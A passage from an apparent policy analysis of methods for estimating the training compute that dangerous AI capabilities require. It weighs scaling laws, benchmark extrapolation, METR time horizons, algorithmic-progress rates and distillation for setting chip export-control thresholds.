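With the middle of both ranges and 90 percent confidence, the formula gives about 10^35 FLOP, close to Cotra's medium-horizon figure of 3 × 10^34. This agreement is weak evidence for the estimates, because a modest change in either guess would have moved the formula's answer by several orders of magnitude. Some combinations of guesses give totals that developers had already passed without transforming the economy, and Barnett and Besiroglu had to adjust their distribution to allow for this, much as Cotra had.

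Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring the slowdown by showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them to say, quickly and accurately, when they were 90 percent sure whether a person had written it. The slowdown is the number of words they needed divided by the number an ideal judge would need. For task length, they suggested using the method to estimate the compute needed to master tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, then comparing the estimates with what programs actually used. They had done neither when they published, and described their results as highly preliminary.

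The scaling law is a further weakness, and better judges wouldn't fix it. The 10,000-token figure for an ideal judge extrapolates the formula about fifteen orders of magnitude beyond 10^26 FLOP. If reducible loss fell as C^−0.17 instead of C^−0.154 from the same starting point, that figure would drop from about 3 × 10^41 to 10^40. The published value of E, 1.69, is also too imprecise for this calculation. To last 10,000 tokens against an ideal judge, a model has to come within 0.00046 nats of the true unpredictability of text, and rounding E to two decimal places could introduce an error ten times that large. With a slowdown of 50, the gap is 0.023 nats, so the imprecision matters less.

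The formula also assumes that enough training data exist. At 2.5 × 10^30 FLOP, the best split between model size and data uses about 1.3 × 10^16 training tokens, roughly 400 times the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

### Why the result is an upper bound

A model that passes for a skilled person can do that person's work, but such close imitation isn't necessary. A Go program, for example, can beat every human player with moves that no human would choose. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore present their result as a "soft" upper bound on the compute a task should need.

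For text, the bound is probably very loose. An ideal judge uses every difference between the model's writing and a person's, including word choice, typing errors and the frequency of commas. A model has to match all of these to go undetected, though few are relevant to planning an experiment or finding a flaw in a program. Developers can also reward a model directly for getting the right answer, which may produce these abilities long before the model's prose becomes indistinguishable from a person's.

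The bound is soft because it could also be too low. The Chinchilla law describes average loss over a broad mixture of text, and expert writing is too rare to affect that average much. A model might pass for a person when writing typical web pages and still make obvious mistakes in virology. Expert writing could also follow a different scaling law, which someone would have to measure.

Even a reliable upper bound would be of limited use for setting an export limit. If the Direct Approach showed that some ability needs at most 10^30 FLOP, keeping a rival just below 10^30 might not deny it that ability, because the true requirement might be 10^26. A government needs a lower bound, an amount of compute below which no developer could succeed. The Direct Approach does not supply one, and neither does Cotra's low end, which she set by observing that smaller training runs had not yet transformed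 the economy.

Epoch AI later built an interactive forecast using the method and warned users that its output did not represent the authors' overall view of when transformative AI would arrive.

### Why neither method isolates a narrow danger

Transformative AI is a much broader target than an ability such as attacking a company network unaided. A model could gain the narrower ability long before it could do most human work, because AI is much better at some tasks than at others, a point Davidson makes about economic tasks. His framework can be used to estimate when AI could automate 30 percent of research and development, so it has some bearing on the automation of AI research. But he warns that it cannot directly predict many strategically important milestones, such as superhuman persuasion and deception.

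Cotra's video-game calculation shows what a narrower estimate would involve. Applying the formula to network attacks would require choosing an animal brain of suitable size and a horizon, the time an attacker waits to learn whether a step worked. Nobody knows what size of brain hacking requires. The horizon is also hard to choose, because an intruder learns within seconds whether a password works, but the whole operation may take weeks.

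The Direct Approach looks more promising here, since in principle it applies to any task for which a model produces a sequence of outputs. For network attacks, the judge would read the commands an intruder typed and decide whether a skilled person or a model had typed them. A researcher would need a large collection of such records to fit a scaling law, and an estimate of how many commands an attack takes. The result would still be an upper bound, and a particularly loose one for this task, because an attack can succeed even if its commands look nothing like a human's, and a program can try thousands of approaches that a person would find too tedious.

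The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, faced the problem when it chose compute limits for an example treaty. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* mentions two ways to give loss a practical meaning. One is the Direct Approach, and the other is to check how closely loss, or compute itself, tracks models' scores on tests of real abilities. It concludes that "nobody knows" how many FLOP any notable dangerous capability takes. One reason it gives is that scaling laws hold algorithms and data quality fixed, while both are improving quickly.

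## Extrapolating from models already measured

Analysts can also estimate a compute requirement from the test scores of existing models. They choose a test that represents the milestone, plot scores against training compute, fit a curve, and find the compute at which the curve reaches a score they consider dangerous. This is the other approach MIRI mentions, and its practical advantage is that analysts can check the curve against each new model.

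### Reading a requirement off a curve

A test score can't fall below 0 or rise above 100 percent. As compute grows, scores typically stay near the bottom, climb steeply and then level off, so analysts fit an S-shaped curve:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × log₁₀(C)

Here p is the share of tasks a model completes and C is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. Using log-odds turns the S-curve into a straight line. The slope, b, is the rise in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute.

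Take an invented test of 100 network-attack tasks and two invented models built with the same methods. The model trained with 10^24 FLOP completes 7 tasks and the one trained with 10^25 completes 20. Their log-odds are −2.59 and −1.39, so the slope is 1.20. Suppose officials decide that a model completing 80 tasks would be dangerous. The log-odds at 80 percent are +1.39, which is 2.77 above the larger model's:

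2.77/1.20 ≈ 2.3 orders of magnitude, so C ≈ 10^25 × 10^2.3 ≈ 2 × 10^27 FLOP

If the smaller model had completed 10 tasks instead of 7, the slope would be 0.81 and the estimate would be about 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP, 13 times the original estimate. Chance could easily produce a difference of three tasks in a hundred. The choice of danger level matters just as much. If officials considered 50 completed tasks dangerous, the original curve would give 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, a fourteenth of the original estimate.

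### Pooling models from different developers

More models would make the estimate of the slope more precise, but a developer usually trains models in only three to five sizes with the same methods. Researchers therefore pool models from many developers.

David Owen's 2024 study, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, extrapolated from the results of existing models on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied language tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Owen found compute predicts average performance over many tasks but not performance on individual ones. Prediction errors on single tasks partly cancel out in an average. A capability milestone such as an unaided network attack is closer to a single task, so Owen's result is discouraging for using these projections to set export-control limits.

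Pooling also mixes developers who get very different results from the same compute. xAI trained Grok-3 with more than 10^26 FLOP, and it scores 139 on Epoch AI's general index of AI ability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came out about a year later, scores 149 and used roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, split the prediction of performance from compute into two steps. They collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to reduce the scores to a few underlying abilities. One of these, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, explained nearly 80 percent of the variation between models, and three together explained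 about 97 percent. Within a family, the main ability score rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, though each family had its own line. A single S-curve for all the families then linked the abilities to performance on harder tasks.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the method to 47 models trained with no more than 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP and used it to predict the scores of 30 larger ones. The predictions were much more accurate than those based on compute alone. The team published its formulas in May 2024, and by September they had proved accurate for 20 models released since, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The method even used the results of much weaker models to predict how GPT-4 would perform as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps.

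This method is of limited use for setting export limits. It predicts a model's performance on a hard task from the same model's scores on easier tests, which don't exist until someone has trained the model. To start from compute instead, an official needs to know how compute relates to ability in that particular model family, and nobody can know this for a family that a Chinese company has yet to build.

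Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting the scores of frontier models. Each began with either training compute or release date. Some went straight to the test score, while others first predicted a general measure of ability. One such measure was the main ability score from Ruan and colleagues' method. The other was Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer. Pimpale and colleagues repeatedly fitted each method to older models and used it to predict newer ones, using 38 models and six tests. The typical errors, in percentage points of test score, were:

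| Forecast starts from | Straight to the score | Through Elo | Through the main ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

An error of about 10 points is tolerable on the steep part of an S-curve. On the invented curve above, going from 45 to 55 percent requires roughly doubling the compute, while going from 80 to 90 percent requires multiplying it by nearly five.

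The two most accurate methods used the release date as their input, which is a poor basis for an export limit. The date reflects the combined effect of more compute, better techniques and everything else that changes over time. It can indicate when the leading developers will reach a score, but a government that restricts chips needs to know what a developer with less compute than the leaders can do.

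Most frontier developers no longer disclose training compute, which limited Pimpale and colleagues' options when they forecast agents' abilities. The best-documented curves of capability against compute therefore come from open-weight models, which are usually weaker than the models regulators worry about most.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any one test is informative only for a while. Once the best models score close to 100 percent, a large improvement in ability hardly changes the result, and a very hard test has the same problem at the bottom. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into one longer scale with this formula:

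score = σ(α × (ability − difficulty))

σ is an S-curve from 0 to 100 percent, and α is how sharply a test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Because the tests had many models in common, the fit could place all of them on one scale, including models that had never taken the same test. The fit used no information about dates or compute.

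Epoch AI's continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Epoch found that the best score rose by about 8 points per year before April 2024 and by about 15 per year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

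In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported a record index score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Three projections would have given a lower score for that month. Extending the older trend of 8 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release in June 2024 gives about 149, which GPT-5 had already passed in August 2025. The trend since September 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year, gives about 167. Ho and colleagues' projection from late 2025, converted to the index's units, does not reach 174 until around the middle of 2027.

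To relate ability to compute, Ho and colleagues used families of models trained with the same methods:

ability = k × ln(C) + b

The constant b rises as methods improve. Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate k for three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and found values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. These small differences in k greatly change the estimate of how much compute is needed. Fable 5.2 is 24 index points above GPT-5, or about one unit on their original scale. Gaining one unit through compute alone takes e^(1/k) times as much compute, which is about 150 times as much if k is 0.20 and about 4,200 times as much if k is 0.12. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the lowest value but had no strong reason to exclude it.

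Both multiples are far above what developers probably used. Fable 5.2 came out 15 months after GPT-5, and if training compute grew 4.4-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports, it increased only six- or sevenfold in that time. Better methods and further training after the main run probably account for much of the difference. A curve fitted to models built with fixed methods can therefore greatly overestimate the compute a future developer will need, and an export limit based on that estimate would be too high.

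The index is also the wrong measure for dangers that depend on ability in a single field. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI research, points out that the index supports only comparisons between models, and that a specialized model can score low despite being very capable in its field. A model trained mainly on biology could be one example. Even general models have uneven abilities. Ho and colleagues' formula underestimated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a programming test and of Google's Gemini models on a test that uses images.

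### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced a more concrete scale in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long human experts take on tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs the model on the same tasks and fits an S-curve to its success rate against human completion time. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the model's working time, since models usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

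Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes in early 2025. GPT-5, released that August, had one of 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so its horizon does not mean it had an even chance on every task of that length.

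Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, related time horizon to training compute in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They mostly inferred the horizons from scores on other tests. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, the log of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the log of compute. A single slope for both families explained 91 percent of the variation left after accounting for differences in level between models and tests.

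The line levelled off for the largest models, which would greatly affect any extrapolation. Whitfill and colleagues suggest that this is partly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest model had too little data for its size. When they corrected for this with the Chinchilla formula, the figure rose to 95 percent. They still didn't consider the evidence decisive, because it came from only two model families.

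Ho and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the slope. They found that their ability scale predicts METR's horizons fairly well. Combined with their average value of k, this relation implies that ten times the compute, with methods unchanged, makes the horizon about four times as long. Going from a 10-hour horizon to a 100-hour one would take about 40 times the compute, or 180 times with the lowest value of k and 23 times with the highest.

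The horizon has also grown faster than forecasters expected. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and METR saw signs in its first data that the doubling time had fallen to four months in 2024. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she had raised her year-end forecast to more than 100 hours. Ho and colleagues' formula gives about 120 hours for Fable 5.2's index score, though this extrapolates far beyond the models they fitted it to.

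Whitfill and colleagues' projected dates for a time horizon of one month, about 170 working hours, now look late. They calculated that models would reach it in 2029 if the simple trend continued, and in 2033 if OpenAI's spending on compute slowed. Their model assumes that only compute limits research on better methods, which rules out a large contribution from AI researchers. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that the horizon had recently been growing about tenfold a year and predicted that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. But in November 2026 METR still found exponential improvement in some abilities, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

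Such long horizons are difficult to measure. The 95 percent range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. METR (2026) had increased its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

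Outside analysts have found the trend more reliable than the individual horizon values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The individual values matter more for an export limit. At the average slope above, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizon becomes an error of a factor of nearly four in compute.

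Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found from data on 228 tasks and 26 models that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Increasing the length of tasks AI can do from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who treats them as equal steps will misjudge how much extra compute the longer tasks need.

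### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Fitting a curve is of little use if an ability appears without warning. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities in language models. On some BIG-Bench tasks, small models did no better than chance while larger ones suddenly did well, which seemed impossible to predict from the small models' scores. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that these jumps depend heavily on how researchers score the task, and that scoring it differently can show smooth progress.

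Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the model has the same independent chance of success at each. As that chance rises from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, the chance of completing the attack rises from 0.1 to 2.8 to 35 percent. Recording only completed attacks would therefore show almost no success and then a jump, hiding the steady improvement that records of individual steps would show.

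Ruan and colleagues found that some apparent jumps also arise because earlier studies tested very few models. A smooth but steep S-curve looks like a jump when only five models are spread across many orders of magnitude. The team tested many more models on four of Wei and colleagues' tasks (subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian), and scores on all four followed smooth curves. Using their measures of general ability and data from models that did only slightly better than chance, they could often predict where scores would start to rise sharply. Predictions from training compute were much worse.

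This evidence favours Schaeffer and colleagues' view that the underlying abilities do not jump. But the all-or-nothing score is often the right one for judging danger, since a half-finished attack may do little harm. A government can get earlier warning by testing the individual steps, but then it has to know which steps matter and how failures at different steps are related. Steep curves, even smooth ones, are hard to forecast from scores near zero. Ho and colleagues think their scale probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests because nearly all models still score close to zero on them.

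### Choosing a dangerous score

Even a perfect curve predicts only a test score, so someone still has to decide which score is dangerous. Most tests are easier to score than real attacks or real research. METR's time-horizon tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can check the results of most of them. METR later found that models did much worse when it judged the whole result instead of using automatic checks. Its November 2026 update included tasks that require judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

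A score can also understate the danger, since it depends on how much effort the testers put in. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools and instructions, and it solved about 33 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. The best publicly known set-up solved 62 percent using the same model, and therefore the same training compute. For January 2026, they forecast scores of 54 percent with a simple set-up and 87 percent with the best ones. An official setting an export limit should assume that an attacker will use a good set-up, so low scores from a quick test are a poor basis for estimating how much compute a capability requires.

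Some tests have a human reference point. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks in machine learning, a score of 1 means that a model matches human experts. This gives a natural danger level for automated AI research, though a narrow one, because the tasks are set in advance and don't test whether a model can choose which problems to work on.

### How far ahead the forecasts work

The method works best for predicting average scores across many tasks, for models only slightly beyond those already measured. Owen found compute to be a useful predictor in that range, and researchers haven't tested the method much outside it. Some of Pimpale and colleagues' tests predicted only two months ahead. An official might reasonably use a fitted curve to estimate how much another tenfold increase in compute would raise an average score across many tasks, provided methods stay about the same.

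AI methods often change, which can make extrapolations inaccurate. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made with their scale in September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, would have underestimated the following year's progress. The error over that year was small, even though they had deliberately chosen the worst moment for the test. AI's growing role in research may now be causing another change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI abilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks research done by AI is probably responsible for most of the increase.

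Forecasts are much worse for a single dangerous ability that is several orders of magnitude of compute away. The analyst has only one kind of task to measure, and current models mostly fail at it. Small errors can change the slope of the trend, and developers will have replaced today's methods by the time anyone trains the model. For example, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that AI agents would match experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, but their 95 percent range ran from August 2025 to May 2033. If training compute kept growing 4.4-fold a year, it would increase about 100,000-fold over that range.

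## How the requirement falls as methods improve

The compute requirement for a milestone falls because developers keep finding better network designs, training procedures and data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, even though better data may account for much of it. If a milestone requires R₀ today and methods improve g-fold each year, the requirement after t years is:

R(t) = R₀ / g^t

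Suppose a milestone requires 10^27 FLOP today and export controls hold a rival to 10^25 FLOP. The rival reaches the milestone once the requirement has fallen by a factor of 100. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, this takes ln(100)/ln(g) years, which is about 4.2 years if g is 3 and two years if g is 10.

Effective compute, the measure Davidson used, expresses the same gain as extra training compute. If g is 3, a run of 10^26 FLOP today is equivalent to a run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP with the methods of two years ago. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the multiple as how many times as much compute a team would have needed to match the later model with the earlier methods, if it had about three months to adapt those methods to the larger scale. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines growth in hardware, spending and algorithms, and conservatively estimates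 that effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

### The 2024 estimate

Analysts can't observe g directly. They usually infer it from the improvement that remains once they have accounted for growth in training compute.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection. They started from the Chinchilla law and replaced its parameters N and training tokens D with "effective" quantities that grow every year:

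N_eff = N × e^(a × years) and D_eff = D × e^(b × years)

Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two gains multiply and g = e^(a + b). The team tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested each on models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute requirement halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes g about 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

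The true uncertainty is larger. When Ho and colleagues pooled their ten best versions, the interval widened to 1.5–17.6 months. Compute and methods improved together over the period, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The formula also assumes all developers have equally good methods at any date. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, calls that assumption "clearly false" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. That article gives a range for g of 1.5 to 64, based on updated data.

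Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that better methods improved performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. The data include no two models with a gain that large between them.

### Estimates from test scores and prices

Text prediction is some distance from the abilities that worry governments. In 2025 Ho and colleagues estimated g from their capability index instead. Among the most capable models, b, the term in their formula that rises as methods improve, grew by 0.297 a year. The average value of k, the effect of compute on ability, was 0.168:

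g = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The estimates range from 1 to 50, depending on which generation of Llama models is used to estimate k. A low k gives a high g because, if compute does less to raise ability, better methods must explain more of the improvement.

Errors in k partly cancel out in projections of the compute requirement, because a lower k implies both a larger multiple and faster progress in methods. With unchanged methods, the multiples for the step from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 were 150 and 4,200, with the lower k giving the larger one. Progress in methods over the 15 months between the two models reduces them to about 29 and 65. An official who took k from one generation and g from another would lose this offset.

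MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses a simpler method. It tracks the least training compute that any model has used to reach each level of a different capability index, and fits a line to the decline at each level. The median decline is 16-fold a year. An average using weights the author chose by judgment is about 60-fold.

Such lines often rest on very few models. For example, Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that gain were repeated every month, it would compound to 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold, per year. A commenter on the forum version of the MIRI post argues that the headline figure is too high but that 3 is too low, because estimates based on pre-training miss the gains from distillation and post-training.

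Falling prices offer another way to estimate how fast methods improve. *The Price of Progress* (2025) takes the falling price of reaching a fixed test score with open-weight models and divides out the falling price of hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes the result as a factor of about 3 a year and lists it beside the 2024 estimate and a guess of 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The three figures are similar, but they do not necessarily confirm one another, because the price estimate concerns the cost of running a model, which can fall at a different rate from the cost of training one.

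### Gains that depend on the size of the training run

The formula for R(t) assumes that better methods save the same fraction of compute in small training runs as in large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that the fraction differs between small and large runs.

The team trained small transformers, the network design behind most current language models, and removed later improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. The improvements and the switch to the transformer together gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate gains. Even with generous allowances for data and other improvements the team did not test, the total gain at this scale stayed below 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

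Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage increases with scale. Epoch AI puts that advantage at 6.3-fold for 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold for 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the team's figure for 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain. A better balance of model size and data contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same period might be only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year.

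The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the result for 2023 extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond them. The experiments also leave out better data, post-training and anything developers have found since 2023.

If the finding holds at larger scales, it strengthens the case for export controls. A developer limited to small runs would gain less from each new method, even a published one, and the simple formula would overstate how quickly that developer catches up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which ability stops improving once methods outrun the available training compute. It also gives a reason for doubt: developers facing a lasting shortage might look for methods that suit small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

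A restricted developer with 10^25 FLOP is much closer to the frontier than Gundlach and colleagues' smallest models were, so it may lose little of the benefit of better methods. Better data could reduce the loss further if it helps at every scale, and Ho thinks data explains most of the recent gain. He points out that DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, which implies a million-fold improvement at a rate of tenfold a year. He argues that the two designs are too similar to account for a gain that large.

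### Which rate to use

The main estimates are:

| Source | Evidence | Yearly gain, g |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments on old and new designs, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction by 231 models | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of running open-weight models, less hardware gains | About 3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Capability index | 6 (1 to 50) |
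| MIRI | Least compute used to reach each index level | 16 (median) or 60 (weighted average) |
| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's judgment in February 2026, including post-training | 10 (2 to 50) |

The two lowest figures cover pre-training up to 2023. Test scores also reflect some post-training, and sometimes training aimed at the tests themselves, which adds less to real ability. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their index estimate because the compute used to train such a model is only part of the compute that produced its abilities.

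The broader measures are more relevant to an export limit, because a rival will use whatever methods it can. A g of about 10, with a range of 2 to 50, is the most defensible choice at present, though it depends heavily on one researcher's judgment. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a similar range for published estimates, from 3 to 60. An official who uses only 3 is relying on a pre-training rate that ended in 2023.

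Depending on the rate within that range, the requirement in the opening example takes 1.2 to 6.6 years to fall from 10^27 to 10^25 FLOP. Projections based on the highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of 25 after one year and 625 after two, so a projection quickly becomes useless unless officials update it.

### Wider access and higher performance

When the compute requirement falls, every developer benefits, including those already ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) separate two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Through the access effect, a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Through the performance effect, a given budget buys better performance over time, which also benefits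 the largest spenders.

In one illustration, a large investor is the first to reach a new capability as methods and hardware improve, followed by a smaller company and then an individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large investor's models can do things that the company's and the individual's cannot yet do.

The access effect means that a fixed cutoff delays a milestone but can't prevent it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training would occupy about 2,500 A100 chips for a year. If g were 10 at every scale, a single A100 could train an equally capable model in a year after 3.4 years of progress. If g were 3, that progress would take about seven years. Scale-dependent gains would make both waits longer. *The Closing Window* argues that regulators must lower a training threshold once developers can build dangerous models beneath it, and that controls based on compute would probably become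 infeasible if one consumer chip were enough to train such a model.

Because of the performance effect, a fixed cutoff keeps some value. Developers above the cutoff will usually reach new dangerous capabilities first, even after developers below it can reach the original milestone. The cutoff then delays different capabilities from those it was chosen to delay, and officials need to ask whether the new ones are worth delaying.

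The delay is most useful when defenders can use it to prepare. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their better models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a much better model might not find a treatment for an agent that a weaker one helped design. A lead also shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling. Once a model gives a novice all the help a model can give, the leader gains nothing from further progress, while others catch up.

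Some dangerous capabilities may never require a large training run. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. Similar specialized tools could help someone develop a biological weapon, and no practical limit on general AI chips would stop a developer from training such a tool.

### Distillation

A follower can also save compute through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a leader's stronger model, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI.

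DistilBERT's 3 percent compute figure leaves out the teacher's training, so distillation lowers the requirement only for a developer with access to a suitable teacher. The first developer to reach a milestone can therefore need much more compute than those who follow. If DistilBERT's ratio applied to a milestone that first took 10^26 FLOP, a follower would need about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Nobody has shown that the ratio holds for dangerous abilities, and the 3 percent of performance that DistilBERT loses could matter in a long task where every step has to succeed. Distillation alone also does not take the student beyond the teacher, so it is more useful for catching up with the leading developer than for overtaking it.

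Chinese developers have kept close to the frontier despite having much less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet on Epoch AI's capability index, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

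A rough calculation shows what such a gap implies. Suppose two developers use equally good methods, one has ten times the other's training compute, and both increase their compute 4.4-fold a year. The smaller developer then trails by:

ln(10)/ln(4.4 × g) years

The calculated lag is about 11 months if g is 3 and about 7 months if g is 10. The observed average fits the faster rate, but it also fits slower progress combined with distillation. The implied g is sensitive to the lag, since a lag of 4 months would imply a g of more than 200 and a lag of 14 months a g of less than 2. Total spending on compute is also an imperfect guide to the size of a training run. If export controls stopped the smaller developer's compute from growing at all, the lag would increase every year.

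The evidence doesn't show how much of the catching up comes from distilling American models. Ho considers how quickly DeepSeek approached the level of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, less puzzling if DeepSeek used a lot of distillation, but he also cites an argument that distillation isn't the whole explanation. For V4, DeepSeek distilled its own specialist models, so it had to train the teacher models as well.

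A limit on chips doesn't stop a developer from collecting another model's answers. The original developer can restrict access to a model on its own servers, but not once the weights are public. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, so a developer without access to frontier models can still train on answers from a fairly strong one.

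### AI that speeds up its own development

All these rates come from past progress, most of it made without much help from AI. There is now evidence that AI is speeding up the research. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged code that represented very high effort on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that this increase implies each researcher's effective output has more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

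Higher output per researcher may not speed up progress by the same amount, because new methods also have to be tested on scarce chips. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is more useful because it concerns the models' abilities. By Mowshowitz's account, those abilities are improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of research done by AI.

The effect on g could be large. On the capability index, ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so doubling the pace squares the yearly growth in effective compute. If a developer's training compute grows 4.4-fold a year and g is 3, its effective compute grows 13-fold a year. Doubling the pace raises that to about 174-fold, and if training compute still grows only 4.4-fold, g rises to about 40. METR's range for the pace, 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one, would put g between 6.5 and more than 500. These figures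 are illustrative, since some of the acceleration may come from extra compute for post-training, and a faster pace on measurable tasks may not extend to every dangerous ability.

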